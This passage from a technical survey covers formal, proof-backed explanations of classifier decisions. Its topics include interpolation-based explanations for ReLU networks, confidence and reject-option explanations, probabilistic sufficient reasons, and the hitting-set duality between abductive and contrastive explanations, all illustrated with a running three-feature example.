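| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolation (weak) | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

Interpolation is the fastest of the three because it needs only one proof, which is easy with every feature set to a known number. However, a feature that interpolation has released from its fixed value may still be constrained by dozens of inequalities. The comparison also puts ranges at some disadvantage, because no tool for computing them on neural networks was available, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own and strictly limited how many times it tried to widen each range.

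They also checked whether the region from either method contained the region from the other, and consistently found that neither did. Interpolation can follow a slanted boundary, but a range may extend further along a single feature. When they started interpolation from the ranges instead, the result always covered strictly more than the ranges alone, but it required 63.5 conditions and 2.5 seconds.

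The 51 conditions are no accident. The heart attack network has 50 hidden units and one competing class, and the other networks show the same pattern:

| Network | Hidden units + competing classes | Conditions (strong) | After quick reduction | After exhaustive reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 50 + 1 | 51.0 | 44.6 | 3.8 |
| Obesity | 40 + 6 | 45.8 | 41.7 | timed out |
| MNIST | 200 + 9 | 209.0 | timed out | timed out |

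So the explanations appear to have the form of the three-step proof above, with one inequality for each hidden unit and one for each competing class. Because the network has many units, the explanations are long even if the reason for the decision is simple.

Much of that length is unnecessary. Exhaustive reduction left an average of fewer than four inequalities per heart attack decision, but it took about 17 seconds instead of 0.04. The time limit was two hours for each dataset, so a timeout on the 50 MNIST images means an average of more than 2.4 minutes per image. That might be acceptable for a single important decision. Shortening interpolants is also an older problem in program verification. *Improving Interpolants for Linear Arithmetic* (Althaus, Beber and colleagues, 2015) reduces the number of linear constraints in an interpolant that a solver has already computed.

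Counting conditions understates how complex the inequalities are. A range contains one feature, while an inequality from a fully connected network can contain all 13, each with its own coefficient. Four such inequalities can therefore have 52 coefficients, whereas about nine ranges describe the same patient's decision.

Labbaf and colleagues also tried two more extreme interpolation methods. The strongest returned only the original instance, and the weakest produced formulas averaging 67,331 conditions on MNIST.

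### Deeper networks

Interpolation time depends more on the network's depth than on the number of features. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, interpolation took hardly any longer, while VeriX, which makes a separate solver call for each pixel, slowed sharply. When they added hidden layers, interpolation slowed more than VeriX did, since each layer adds case splits that the proof must resolve.

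In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) avoid many of these splits by using the state of each hidden unit at the instance. One technique, guiding, keeps the full encoding but makes the solver first try the case that each ReLU takes at the instance. This changes only the order of the search, so it cannot make an explanation invalid.

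The other technique, fixing, encodes only the case each unit is in for the given instance and adds the conditions for those cases to the explanation. For (1, 1, 3), this reduces the network to o = 2x1 + x3 and adds the conditions 2x1 + x3 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3. Any input that meets these conditions puts both units in the same cases, so the reduced network gives the same score as the original, and the guarantee also holds for the original network.

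Fixing the state of every unit excludes the parts of the class region where some unit changes state. A hybrid method therefore looks for a slightly altered input with a different class, and fixes only the units that have the same state for that input and the instance. In the running example, the second unit is inactive at (1, 1, 3) but active at (0, 4, 3), which belongs to c2. The hybrid method would fix only the first unit, and could still arrive at the exact boundary S ≥ 0.

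Kolárik and colleagues tested these methods on networks with 50 units per layer. Those for digits, traffic signs and small colour photographs had up to 14 hidden layers, and the two medical networks had up to eight. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes. Interpolation without guiding or fixing never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing all units was fastest on the medical data and the traffic signs, but ran out of time on some deeper networks for digits and photographs. The hybrid method was usually the fastest or second fastest.

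VeriX was much slower than the interpolation methods on the images but slightly faster than all of them on the heart attack data. With 200 units per layer, VeriX failed on most of the image networks and again did well on the medical ones. Kolárik and colleagues could not run its successor, VeriX+, on their tests and left a comparison with the neuron-merging method of Bassan and colleagues to future work, so the results show an advantage over one older tool. The networks described as deep are also fairly small, since 14 layers of 50 units make 700 ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues explained decisions of a network with 230,000 ReLUs, although their guarantees hold only within a small distance of each image, whereas those from interpolation have no such limit.

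Kolárik and colleagues found that, with the strong method, fixing all units widened the explanations on heart attack networks with one to four layers. Every explanation from guiding alone lay inside the corresponding one from fixing. With weaker methods, the regions often overlapped without either containing the other. The running example suggests why fixing can widen an explanation. With the strong method, the direct proof gives "2x1 + x3 ≥ 5 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3 − 3". With both units fixed, the limit on x2 comes from the added condition, which requires only that the second unit stay inactive, not that it be as far from activation as it is at the instance. The explanation becomes "2x1 + x3 ≥ 5 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3", and coverage rises from 30.3 to 60.7 per cent.

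### Curved boundaries

A ReLU network divides its input space with flat surfaces, so linear inequalities can always describe a class exactly. Networks with sigmoid units have curved boundaries. Even when a boundary is made of many small flat pieces, a single curve might approximate it with a shorter description.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *NIL*, compute interpolants that are polynomial inequalities. Their algorithm treats the search as classification. It samples points that satisfy A and points that satisfy B, and trains a support vector machine to separate them with a polynomial of limited degree. A solver then checks whether the polynomial separates all such points, not just the samples. If the check fails, the solver supplies a counterexample, and the algorithm repeats the training with that point included.

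In one example from Chen and colleagues, A is y ≥ x² and B is y ≤ 0.8 − cos x. An earlier method that uses only linear constraints needs four alternatives joined by "or", and works only on a bounded domain. NIL finds the single inequality 15x² < 4 + 20y, which works everywhere. The polynomial is far shorter, but checking it requires polynomial arithmetic, which can be much slower than linear arithmetic. Chen and colleagues designed NIL for verifying programs. A network with hundreds of features and hidden units would be much harder to handle than this two-variable example.

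### The triviality objection

In the running example, the weak interpolant S ≥ 0 is the whole class region, so it only restates the classifier. Darwiche objects that the weakest possible condition is worthless because it would explain every c1 decision in the same way, and that objection applies here. Coverage is the main advantage of space explanations over boxes, but each increase in coverage brings an explanation closer to this weakest condition.

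Restating a classifier can make it easier to understand, but only if the classifier is small. In this example, the inequality S ≥ 0 replaces two hidden units with three coefficients, which show at a glance how the features offset each other. The class region of a larger network may consist of a huge number of linear pieces, and a formula that lists them would be no easier to understand than the weights.

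A stronger interpolant restores a connection to the instance, but not a very informative one. S ≥ 17 means that every input scoring at least as high as this one is also in c1. This is like telling a refused loan applicant that the bank refuses everyone with an equally bad score.

The objection has less force for the explanations that the tools produce. *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, by Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, reports that weak explanations on the heart attack data covered an average of 0.35 per cent of the feature space, and strong ones 0.00077 per cent. A box that allows about 65 per cent of the range of each of the 13 features would have the same volume as the average weak explanation. These explanations cover far less than the full class region. However, they avoid being trivial because the algorithm can prove the classification only over a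 limited region, and a better algorithm would remove that limit.

A deliberate limit on the features is a sounder reply. For any chosen set of features, there is exactly one weakest condition on them that guarantees the class whatever the others are. In the running example, the three pairs of features give:

- 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16, with a coverage of 73.3 per cent;
- 3x1 ≥ 2x2, with a coverage of 66.7 per cent;
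- 5x3 ≥ 4x2, with a coverage of 60 per cent.

Each pair is also one of the three abductive explanations of the decision, and each inequality generalises the corresponding fixed values. "x1 is at least two thirds of x2" is easy to read and covers most of the domain. It is not trivial, because many c1 inputs do not satisfy it, so different c1 decisions can have different explanations. However, someone must choose the features, and each of the three choices gives a different inequality. Computing such a condition exactly for a large network also takes a lot of computation, because the condition must hold for all values of the features left out.

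### Slices, projections and geometric summaries

Another way to make a long formula readable is to show only a slice of it, with all but two or three features fixed at the instance's values. SpEXplAIn can explain a slice directly by interpolating only the features left free. With x3 = 3, the weak interpolant of the running example is 6x1 − 4x2 ≥ −15, which is exact within that slice. On the heart attack data, exhaustive reduction left an average of 9.4 conditions for a slice when SpEXplAIn computed it directly, and 17.4 when it first explained the whole decision. But a slice gives no guarantee for a patient who differs in any of the fixed features, so its coverage in the full space is again zero.

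A projection shows which values of the chosen features are possible for some value of the others, so it can make an explanation look much more general than it is. The projection of S ≥ 0 onto x1 and x3 fills the whole square, because every pair of values satisfies the condition when x2 = 0. A viewer could conclude that neither feature matters. The weakest explanations of the heart attack network had the same problem, since the projections that Labbaf and colleagues examined were completely full.

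Two-dimensional slices can also make explanations look larger than they are. Leopardi and colleagues found that slices of the weak explanations covered 49 per cent of the plane on average, although the explanations themselves covered only 0.35 per cent of the 13-dimensional space.

Leopardi and colleagues instead summarise an explanation by its geometry. They estimate its volume from random points, which took about 10 seconds for a million points, with an average error of 7 per cent. They also look for the longest line segment inside the region, since the direction of the segment relates the features to each other. For one patient, the segment gives the condition

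- age between 0.3 and 1, and cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096 × age,

where both features run from 0 to 1. This is short, and it still guarantees the class within the snapshot. However, it is a line with no area, so it gives up the advantage over fixed values. The slope may also reflect the shape of the domain more than the network. In the running example, the diagonal of the cube from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 4, 4) lies entirely in the region of c1, and no segment in the cube is longer. The summary would be "x1 = x2 = x3", a relation that plays no part in how the network decides. Two other diagonals of the cube are just as long and also lie in the region.

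For digits, Leopardi and colleagues compute the point of the region closest to zero, which is roughly the darkest image that the explanation still covers. Pixels that stay bright in this image matter for the guarantee. Strong explanations gave dense images that resembled the digit, and weak ones gave sparse, blurred images, so they consider the strong ones more suitable. However, a strong explanation stays close to the original image, so its darkest image will naturally resemble the original. Judged by resemblance alone, the best explanation would be the original image itself, which covers nothing else. In the running example, the closest point to zero is about (1.67, 0, 1.39) under S ≥ 17 and (0, 0, 0) under S ≥ 0, which would be a completely black image.

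### Evidence on readability

Leopardi and colleagues describe their raw formulas as unreadable, and Labbaf and colleagues report that the simplification commands of two standard solvers did not help enough. In the tests on deeper networks, a single explanation could take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX.

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion without interpolation. They record which hidden units are active for an input and write down the inequalities that keep every unit in that state. Where these inequalities hold, the network is a single linear function, so one more inequality for each competing class guarantees the decision. They then remove every inequality that the others imply. The explanation still tends to get longer as the number of units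 grows, and each inequality can contain every input feature. They call such explanations "arguably not very satisfying" and suggest training networks with many zero weights, so that each inequality contains fewer features.

They also propose reporting the range of each feature within the region, which is much shorter, but the ranges alone do not guarantee the class. In the running example, the region x2 ≤ x1 + x3 reaches both ends of every feature's domain, so its ranges describe the whole cube, including all of c2.

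None of this work measures whether people understand the explanations. Labbaf, Leopardi and their colleagues count conditions and judge plots by eye, and Woods and colleagues leave feedback from users and regulators to future work. Such feedback could matter for one of Labbaf and colleagues' plots, in which the heart attack network predicts high risk as age rises and blood pressure falls. They present this as an example of a relation that resembles real-world phenomena, but doctors usually count high blood pressure as a risk factor, so a cardiologist might take the plot as a sign of a fault in the network or its data. Separate ranges for age and blood pressure could not have shown the relation, but the proof guarantees only that the network behaves this way, and noticing that it perhaps should not requires medical knowledge.

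## Explaining scores, confidence levels and other numerical outputs

The explanations so far guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. Many models output a number instead, such as a house price or an interest rate, and most classifiers compute a score before they pick a class. Guaranteeing exactly the same number is usually too strict, because a slight change in almost any feature moves a price by a few cents. An explanation of a number therefore needs a target, which is a chosen set of values that the output is guaranteed to stay within.

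### A definition for any kind of output

Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability via Short Formulas*, give a definition that includes the target. It starts from a very broad notion of a logic, with four parts:

- a set of inputs, which logicians call models;
- a set of formulas, which may also be programs or neural networks;
- a valuation v, which gives each formula a value on each input;
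- a measure of each formula's size.

The values may be true and false, numbers from 0 to 1 as in Łukasiewicz logic, or anything else. Suppose a formula φ has a value in the target set B on the input a. An explanation is a formula ψ of the smallest possible size for which

- v(a, ψ) is in B;
- for every input b: if v(b, ψ) is in B, then v(b, φ) is in B.

If the values are true and false and the target is "true", the first condition means that ψ is true of the instance, and the second means that ψ entails the decision.

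In one of their examples, the inputs are whole numbers and the formulas are polynomials. The question is why x⁵ − 2x⁴ − x³ − 5x² − 2x − 3 is positive at x = 4, where its value is 357. The target is the set of positive whole numbers, and the explanation is x − 3, which is positive at 4. The polynomial equals (x − 3)(x² + 1)(x² + x + 1), and the last two factors are positive for every x, so the polynomial is positive whenever x − 3 is. Size counts every variable, constant and operation, so x − 3 has size 3. No shorter formula works, because x and any positive constant are also positive at x = 1, where the polynomial equals −12.

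If the target is exactly 357, x − 3 no longer qualifies, but x + 353, which also has size 3, does. Since x + 353 equals 357 only at x = 4, it merely restates the input.

A tolerance ε defines a target between these two. In both conditions, every value within distance ε of a member of B then counts as in the target. For a predicted price of 300,000 and a tolerance of 10,000, the explanation must guarantee a price between 290,000 and 310,000.

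Finding the smallest formula is hard even for true-or-false values. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that, in propositional logic, deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The difficulty comes from two nested questions, whether a short formula exists and whether it holds for all inputs. The same result follows for many logics whose satisfiability problem is in NP.

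They also prove that, in propositional logic, some list of the instance's own feature values is always among the smallest explanations of a "true" output. Any explanation can be rewritten as several complete descriptions of its features joined by "or". The instance satisfies exactly one of these, and that one is an explanation by itself. It is no longer than the original, but it usually covers fewer inputs. Because the definition minimises length and ignores coverage, it can select a narrow explanation over a broader one that is only slightly longer.

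For some formulas, the difficulty depends on which output needs explaining. If the formula consists of "or" statements joined by "and", explaining why it is true is only NP-complete, because it is easy to check whether such a formula is true for every input. Jaakkola and colleagues tested this on the problem of choosing points in a network so that every other point has a chosen neighbour. Their solver explained why a choice succeeded in networks of up to 550 points, but explained failures only in networks of 10 to 50 points.

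### How the target changes the explanations

The running example computes the score o before it assigns a class, and o = 5 for the instance (1, 1, 3). When we fix two features at the instance's values and let the third vary over its domain, the score has these ranges:

- with x1 and x2 fixed, from 2 to 6;
- with x1 and x3 fixed, exactly 5;
- with x2 and x3 fixed, from 3 to 11.

If only one feature is fixed, the score can fall much lower, to −10 when that feature is x1, −4 when it is x2 and −1 when it is x3. The abductive explanations for different targets follow from these numbers.

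| Target | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| o ≥ 0 (class c1) | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |
| o ≥ 3 | {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} |
| o ≥ 4 | {x1, x3} |
| o within 3 of the original 5 | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3} |
| o within 6 of the original 5 | {x3}, {x1, x2} |

No explanation exists for any target above 5, because the instance misses the target. A lower bound and a tolerance can also favour different explanations. {x2, x3} guarantees a score of at least 3 but allows scores as high as 11, while {x1, x2} keeps the score closer to 5 but lets it fall to 2. A lower bound suits someone who wants to know why a score is high enough, and a tolerance suits someone who wants to know why a price is what it is. Meeting the target in the last row of the table doesn't even guarantee the class, because that target includes negative scores.

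Darwiche's theory of explanation depends only on the class that each input gets, which is not enough when the target is numerical. The linear score S = 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 gives the same class as the network on every input. Its lowest value is 2 when {x1, x2} is fixed, 5 when {x1, x3} is fixed and 11 when {x2, x3} is fixed. If the target is S ≥ 6, the only abductive explanation is {x2, x3}, which is one of the two that the target o ≥ 4 excludes. Two models can therefore make identical decisions but have different explanations for their scores.

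Handling such targets requires only a small change to the solver's constraints. In the running example, the last constraint, o < 0, becomes o < 3 for the target o ≥ 3, or "o < 2 or o > 8" for a tolerance of 3. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the tolerance form for regression, the prediction of numbers, with one constraint for each side. *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining neural networks, defines its guarantee for any property of the output.

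They mainly study an extension of neural additive models in which each subnetwork may use a few features instead of one. They prove that finding minimum-size explanations is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even with a fixed limit on the number of features per subnetwork. They therefore also propose a stricter condition, under which a free feature may take a different value in each subnetwork. A solver can then bound each subnetwork separately and add the bounds.

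Any explanation that passes this stricter test is valid, but some valid explanations fail it. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, two subnetworks share the yes-or-no feature x2. They output −2 and 3 when x2 = 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 = 1, so the total is always 1. The separate lower bounds add up to −4, so the method would keep x2 in the explanation even though changing it does not affect the score.

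### Preserving a model's confidence

Boosted trees add up the outputs of many decision trees, and a sigmoid function turns the total score into a confidence between 0 and 1. An ordinary abductive explanation guarantees only that the score stays on the same side of 0, the score that corresponds to a confidence of 0.5. The same explanation can therefore cover one patient for whom the model's confidence is 98 per cent and another for whom it is barely above 50 per cent.

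*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) measures this with an explanation's minimum confidence threshold, the score closest to 0 among all inputs that satisfy the explanation. An optimiser finds the threshold by fixing the listed features and minimising the score for the positive class, or maximising it for the negative class. In the running example, the thresholds of {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} and {x1, x3} are 2, 3 and 5. If a sigmoid converted these scores, the guaranteed confidences would be 0.88, 0.95 and 0.99.

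Changing the test in the deletion algorithm gives an explanation with a chosen minimum confidence. The algorithm now frees a feature only if the worst score still reaches a threshold τ. One pass is still enough, because fixing more features can never lower the worst-case confidence. A threshold on the confidence works equally well, since each confidence corresponds to exactly one score.

Chagas and colleagues explained 100 predictions per class on four datasets. They set τ at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the instance's own score. The table gives averages for the positive class.

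| Data | Features | Model's confidence in the instance | Ordinary explanation: guaranteed confidence, length | With τ at 75%: guaranteed confidence, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 0.84 | 0.59, 3.5 features | 0.81, 5.3 features |
| Adult | 14 | 0.87 | 0.58, 4.9 features | 0.84, 6.7 features |
| Mushroom | 22 | 0.99 | 0.62, 3.3 features | 0.99, 8.0 features |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.92 | 0.52, 13.3 features | 0.89, 19.1 features |

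The ordinary explanations have low guarantees because the deletion algorithm keeps freeing features as long as the class stays the same, which tends to push the worst case towards the boundary.

The explanations become 44 per cent longer on Spambase and more than double in length on the mushroom data. Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest because the six features added on Spambase are only about a tenth of the 57 available, but a reader sees only the features in the explanation.

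For between 1 and 34 per cent of the predictions, depending on the dataset and class, the search found an explanation with a higher guaranteed confidence than the ordinary one and the same length. An explanation with a higher guarantee need not contain all the features of the ordinary one. For one person in the Adult data, the ordinary explanation lists five features, including age and occupation, and guarantees a confidence of 0.51. A six-feature explanation drops age and occupation, adds three other features and guarantees 0.89.

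These guarantees concern the number the model computes. If the model is overconfident, a guaranteed confidence of 0.89 doesn't mean that 89 per cent of such predictions are correct.

### Explaining why a model declines to answer

Some classifiers have a reject option: they give no answer when the score is too close to the decision boundary and leave the case to a person. A linear model with this option declines when its score falls between two thresholds, t₋ and t₊. An explanation of a positive answer must keep the score above t₊, while an explanation of a refusal must keep it between t₋ and t₊.

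In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) use a method called MINABRO to compute minimum-size explanations for both cases. Suppose a linear model uses the score S from above and declines to answer when S is between −9 and 9. The instance (1, 1, 3) scores 17, so the model answers c1. With no feature fixed, the lowest possible score is −16. As in the algorithm for neural additive models, fixing a feature raises this minimum by an amount that does not depend on the other features, so MINABRO can fix the features in order of gain, largest first. Fixing x3 raises the minimum to −1, and also fixing x2 raises it to 11, which is above the threshold of 9. The explanation is therefore {x2, x3}, and no smaller set works.

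Sorting the features is not enough to explain a refusal, because fixing a feature may do much to keep the score below t₊ but little to keep it above t₋. MINABRO gives each feature a variable that is 1 if the explanation includes it and 0 if not. An integer program then minimises their sum while keeping the highest possible score below t₊ and the lowest above t₋. For example, the input (0.5, 1, 1) scores 4. If x2 is free, the score stays between −8 and 8, so {x1, x3} explains the refusal. Freeing x1 would allow a score of 25, and freeing x3 would allow a score of 19.

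The width of the band limits how short such explanations can be. Over its whole domain, x1 can move the score by 24, x2 by 16 and x3 by 20. With a band of width 18, x2 is therefore the only feature an explanation could leave out, whatever the input. This can explain why every explanation of a refusal on the Pima diabetes data needed all eight features when the band was only 0.08 wide.

Fernandes and Rocha tested logistic regression, a linear model, on ten datasets. They compared MINABRO with AbLinRO, an earlier method by Rocha Filho and colleagues that guarantees only subset-minimality.

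| Data | Features | MINABRO, answered | MINABRO, declined | AbLinRO, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Spambase | 57 | 28.2 | 44.0 | 48.9 |
| Sonar | 60 | 42.3 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 784 | 253 | 533 | 573 |

Solving the integer program is NP-hard, but it was fast in the experiments. On MNIST, MINABRO took 0.17 seconds per refusal, compared with 65 seconds for AbLinRO, which solves a separate linear program for each feature. On the other nine datasets, MINABRO averaged less than 6 milliseconds. The heart disease result is suspicious because AbLinRO's explanations of refusals are shorter on average than MINABRO's. This is impossible if both methods explained the same refusals correctly and MINABRO's explanations are the shortest possible.

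Even at minimum size, these explanations are not short. Someone who asks why the model declined to classify an email would have to read 44 feature values. This work and that of Chagas and colleagues both fix features at exact values and leave ranges to future work.

### Accepting a stated probability

Explanations can be much shorter if they are allowed to have exceptions. A set of features is a δ-sufficient reason if, with those features fixed and the rest chosen at random, the class stays the same with probability at least δ. If δ = 1 and there are finitely many inputs, this is the ordinary condition for a sufficient reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines a global version, which averages this probability over all inputs instead of using a single instance.

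*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows how much shorter an explanation can be if it only has to hold with high probability. The example is a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1. For an input with "yes" everywhere, an explanation that guarantees the output needs the first feature and any 250 others. The first feature alone is enough with a probability of at least 0.999999, since about half of the other 999 features will be "yes" by chance.

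In the running example, with the free features spread evenly over their domains, the probability of class c1 is as follows:

- no feature fixed, 91.1 per cent;
- x1 = 1, 84.4 per cent;
- x2 = 1, 98.3 per cent;
- x3 = 3, 99.87 per cent;
- any two of these fixed, 100 per cent.

If 99 per cent is enough, x3 alone explains the decision. If 90 per cent is enough, the explanation is empty, because c1 is so common. An empty explanation can be accurate, but it gives the person no reason for the decision. Anchors can also produce empty explanations when one class is very common. In Fernandes and Rocha's tests on credit card data, where the classes are very unequal, its explanations of answered cases averaged 0.19 features.

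Fixing x1 = 1 lowers the probability from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent, because low values of x1 favour c2. When an explanation guarantees the output, adding a feature never breaks the guarantee, and the deletion algorithm relies on this. Suppose the algorithm instead requires a probability of 90 per cent and tests x3, then x2, then x1. It frees x3, keeps x2 because x1 alone gives only 84.4 per cent, and then frees x1. The result is {x2}, although the probability is above 90 per cent with no features fixed. In this case, a second pass would free x2.

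Even with repeated passes, removing features one at a time can fail to find a subset-minimal set. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues describe a decision tree with three features. The class is certain when all three are fixed, has a probability of 50 per cent when one or two are fixed, and 62.5 per cent when none is. If the required probability is 62.5 per cent, the algorithm cannot remove any single feature from the full set, even though the empty set qualifies. Finding a subset-minimal set for a decision tree is easy when the explanation must guarantee the class. For explanations that only need to reach a required probability δ, Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a set for every δ unless P = NP.

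Linear models with yes-or-no features are easier. If each free feature is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", one can sort the features by how strongly they support the decision and add them from the top. The remaining difficulty is computing the probability exactly, which is hard when it lies very close to δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore draw a new threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε. This threshold is unlikely to fall very close to any probability that matters, so estimates from random samples are good enough. The method runs in polynomial time, but they note that it already takes a lot of computation for 500 features, a tolerance ε of 0.1 and a failure rate of 1 per cent.

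A probabilistic explanation of any model can be checked by random sampling, without access to the model's internal structure. About 26,500 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within one percentage point, with 99 per cent confidence, however many features the model has. Proving that an explanation always holds requires a solver and can take hours for a large network.

However, the guarantee no longer applies to every input. The input (0, 4, 3) belongs to c2 but satisfies "x3 = 3", the 99.87 per cent explanation for c1. The percentage also depends on how the random inputs are drawn. If most real inputs had a low x1 and a high x2, exceptions would be much more common than one in 768.

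### Probabilistic explanations with weights

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) explain a numerical output with a short weighted sum, which, unlike a list of features, shows whether each feature in it raised or lowered the number. They first convert all features to yes-or-no statements, with the values +1 and −1. An explanation gives non-zero weights to at most k statements, and the sum must equal the model's output for the instance being explained. In their example, a customer gets a loan at 8 per cent interest, with a low debt ratio contributing −3 points and a short credit history +11.

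The relevance error measures the quality of an explanation. It is the average, over all inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance, of a quarter of the squared difference between the model's output for that input and its output for the instance. Outputs are scaled from −1 to 1. Minimising this error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, because the algorithm must both choose the statements and count over exponentially many inputs.

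They therefore minimise the fidelity error, which measures how well the sum predicts the model's output on random inputs near the instance. A parameter σ controls how near these are, and they prove that

- relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ × fidelity error.

On the inputs that count for the relevance error, the sum equals the model's output at the instance, so the relevance error is the fidelity error averaged over only those inputs. They include every input that agrees with the instance on the k statements, so their total probability is at least 1/(1 + e^−σ)ᵏ. Restricting an average of non-negative numbers to a part with probability q can multiply it by at most 1/q, so the relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ times the fidelity error.

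With five statements and σ = 0, which makes all inputs equally likely, the factor is 32, so the bound is loose. With σ = 3, the factor is only 1.28. But each statement then changes with a probability of less than 5 per cent, so the bound is tight only for inputs that closely resemble the instance.

Koriche and colleagues solve the problem with an exact integer program and with a faster approximate method. Both consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME, whose sums often do not match the model's output even at the instance being explained. The errors of the two methods rarely differed by more than a few hundredths. The exact method proved its solutions optimal within seconds on small and medium datasets, but not on the largest.

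Because the relevance error is an average, one value can describe different situations. An error of 0.01 could mean that every covered input gets an output 0.2 away from the instance's output. If the instance's output is at one end of the scale, the same error could also mean that 99 per cent of covered inputs get exactly that output and the remaining 1 per cent get the opposite extreme.

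## Finding all the valid justifications of one decision

The order in which the deletion algorithm tests the features determines which explanation it returns. In the running example, the feature it tests first becomes free, and the other two stay fixed. Starting with x2 gives {x1, x3}, starting with x1 gives {x2, x3}, and starting with x3 gives {x1, x2}. Class c1 requires the score S = 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 to be at least 0. All three explanations guarantee c1, because under them S cannot fall below 5, 11 and 2 respectively.

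The algorithm can never free a second feature, because no single fixed value guarantees c1. If only x1 = 1 is fixed, the input can be (1, 4, 0). If only x2 = 1 is fixed, it can be (0, 1, 0), and if only x3 = 3 is fixed, it can be (0, 4, 3). All three inputs belong to c2.

The three explanations are equally correct. Each guarantees the class, none contains a superfluous feature, and all have the same length. Any one feature can vary freely without changing the class, as long as the other two keep their values. But a reader who sees only {x1, x3} may conclude that x2 is irrelevant to the decision, and a reader who sees only {x1, x2} will think x2 is essential.

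The deletion algorithm can produce any abductive explanation X, since testing the features outside X first always yields X. An auditor can therefore choose the testing order to look for faults. Marques-Silva describes a published decision tree for diagnosing a form of meningitis. It predicts the disease for every patient who is over five and lives in a rural area, even one with none of the symptoms that the tree tests for. Testing the symptoms first exposes this fault, whereas another order might return an explanation that includes a stiff neck and looks reasonable.

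Trying every order of the features would be an inefficient way to find all explanations. Thirteen features can be ordered in more than six billion ways, but a decision based on them has at most 1,716 abductive explanations, as shown below.

### Hitting-set duality

Better methods use the contrastive explanations of the same decision. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with each set in the family, and it is minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* proves that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

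The proof needs only one observation: a set X of features suffices exactly when changing the features outside X cannot change the decision.

- Every sufficient set X meets every contrastive explanation Y. Some input changes the decision by changing only features in Y. If X and Y had no feature in common, this input would agree with the instance on all of X, so X would not suffice.
- Every set X that meets all contrastive explanations suffices. If it did not, changing the features outside X could change the decision. Some minimal part of those outside features would then be a contrastive explanation that X does not meet.

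The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient sets are the abductive explanations. Conversely, changing the features in a set Y can change the decision exactly when the features outside Y do not suffice for it. Then no abductive explanation lies entirely outside Y, so Y contains at least one feature from each. The argument requires a finite number of features, but each feature may have infinitely many values.

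In the running example, (0, 4, 3) differs from the instance in x1 and x2, (1, 4, 0) in x2 and x3, and (0, 1, 0) in x1 and x3. No change to a single feature alters the decision, so these three pairs are the contrastive explanations. Any two features are enough to include at least one from every pair, but one feature is not. The minimal hitting sets are therefore the same three pairs, which are the abductive explanations found above.

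A decision's abductive and contrastive explanations usually differ. The admitted student in Shih and colleagues' example had three abductive explanations: work experience and grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades. The minimal hitting sets of these three are the decision's five contrastive explanations: work experience with any one of the other three features, and grades with either first application or exam. We can list them without running the model again.

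The theorem comes from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, a way to find which broken components would explain a device's misbehaviour. In Marques-Silva's translation, a component works if its feature keeps the instance's value, and the misbehaviour is an output other than class c. A minimal set of components that cannot all be working is an abductive explanation, and a minimal set of broken components that would explain the misbehaviour is a contrastive one.

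Duality also implies that if changing one feature alone can change the decision, that feature is in every abductive explanation. A feature is in at least one abductive explanation exactly when it is in at least one contrastive explanation, so checking whether gender is in any valid explanation requires searching only one of the two families. This search takes polynomial time for a decision tree, but Marques-Silva reports that for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks it is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

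The theorem no longer holds if a contrastive explanation must change the decision to one particular class. For the question "why influenza and not pneumonia?", the hitting sets are the minimal sets of features that rule out pneumonia, and these may not be enough to guarantee influenza.

### An algorithm that lists every explanation

For naive Bayes classifiers, an algorithm can list the abductive explanations directly, with only polynomial time between one and the next. For most other models, the list has to come from the contrastive explanations. One could first find every contrastive explanation and then compute the hitting sets, but there may be so many contrastive explanations that the search never reaches an abductive one. Marques-Silva gives an algorithm that finds both kinds as it goes, with the help of two solvers:

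1. A propositional solver has one yes-or-no variable for each feature, meaning "this feature is free". It proposes any combination that its clauses allow.
2. An arithmetic solver searches for an input that keeps the instance's values on the fixed features but belongs to another class.
3. If it finds one, the free features contain a contrastive explanation. The algorithm shrinks the free set by fixing features again for as long as the decision can still change. It then adds the clause "at least one of the remaining features is fixed".
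4. If there is no such input, the fixed features contain an abductive explanation. The algorithm grows the free set, as in the deletion algorithm, until it can free nothing more. It then adds the clause "at least one of the features still fixed is free".
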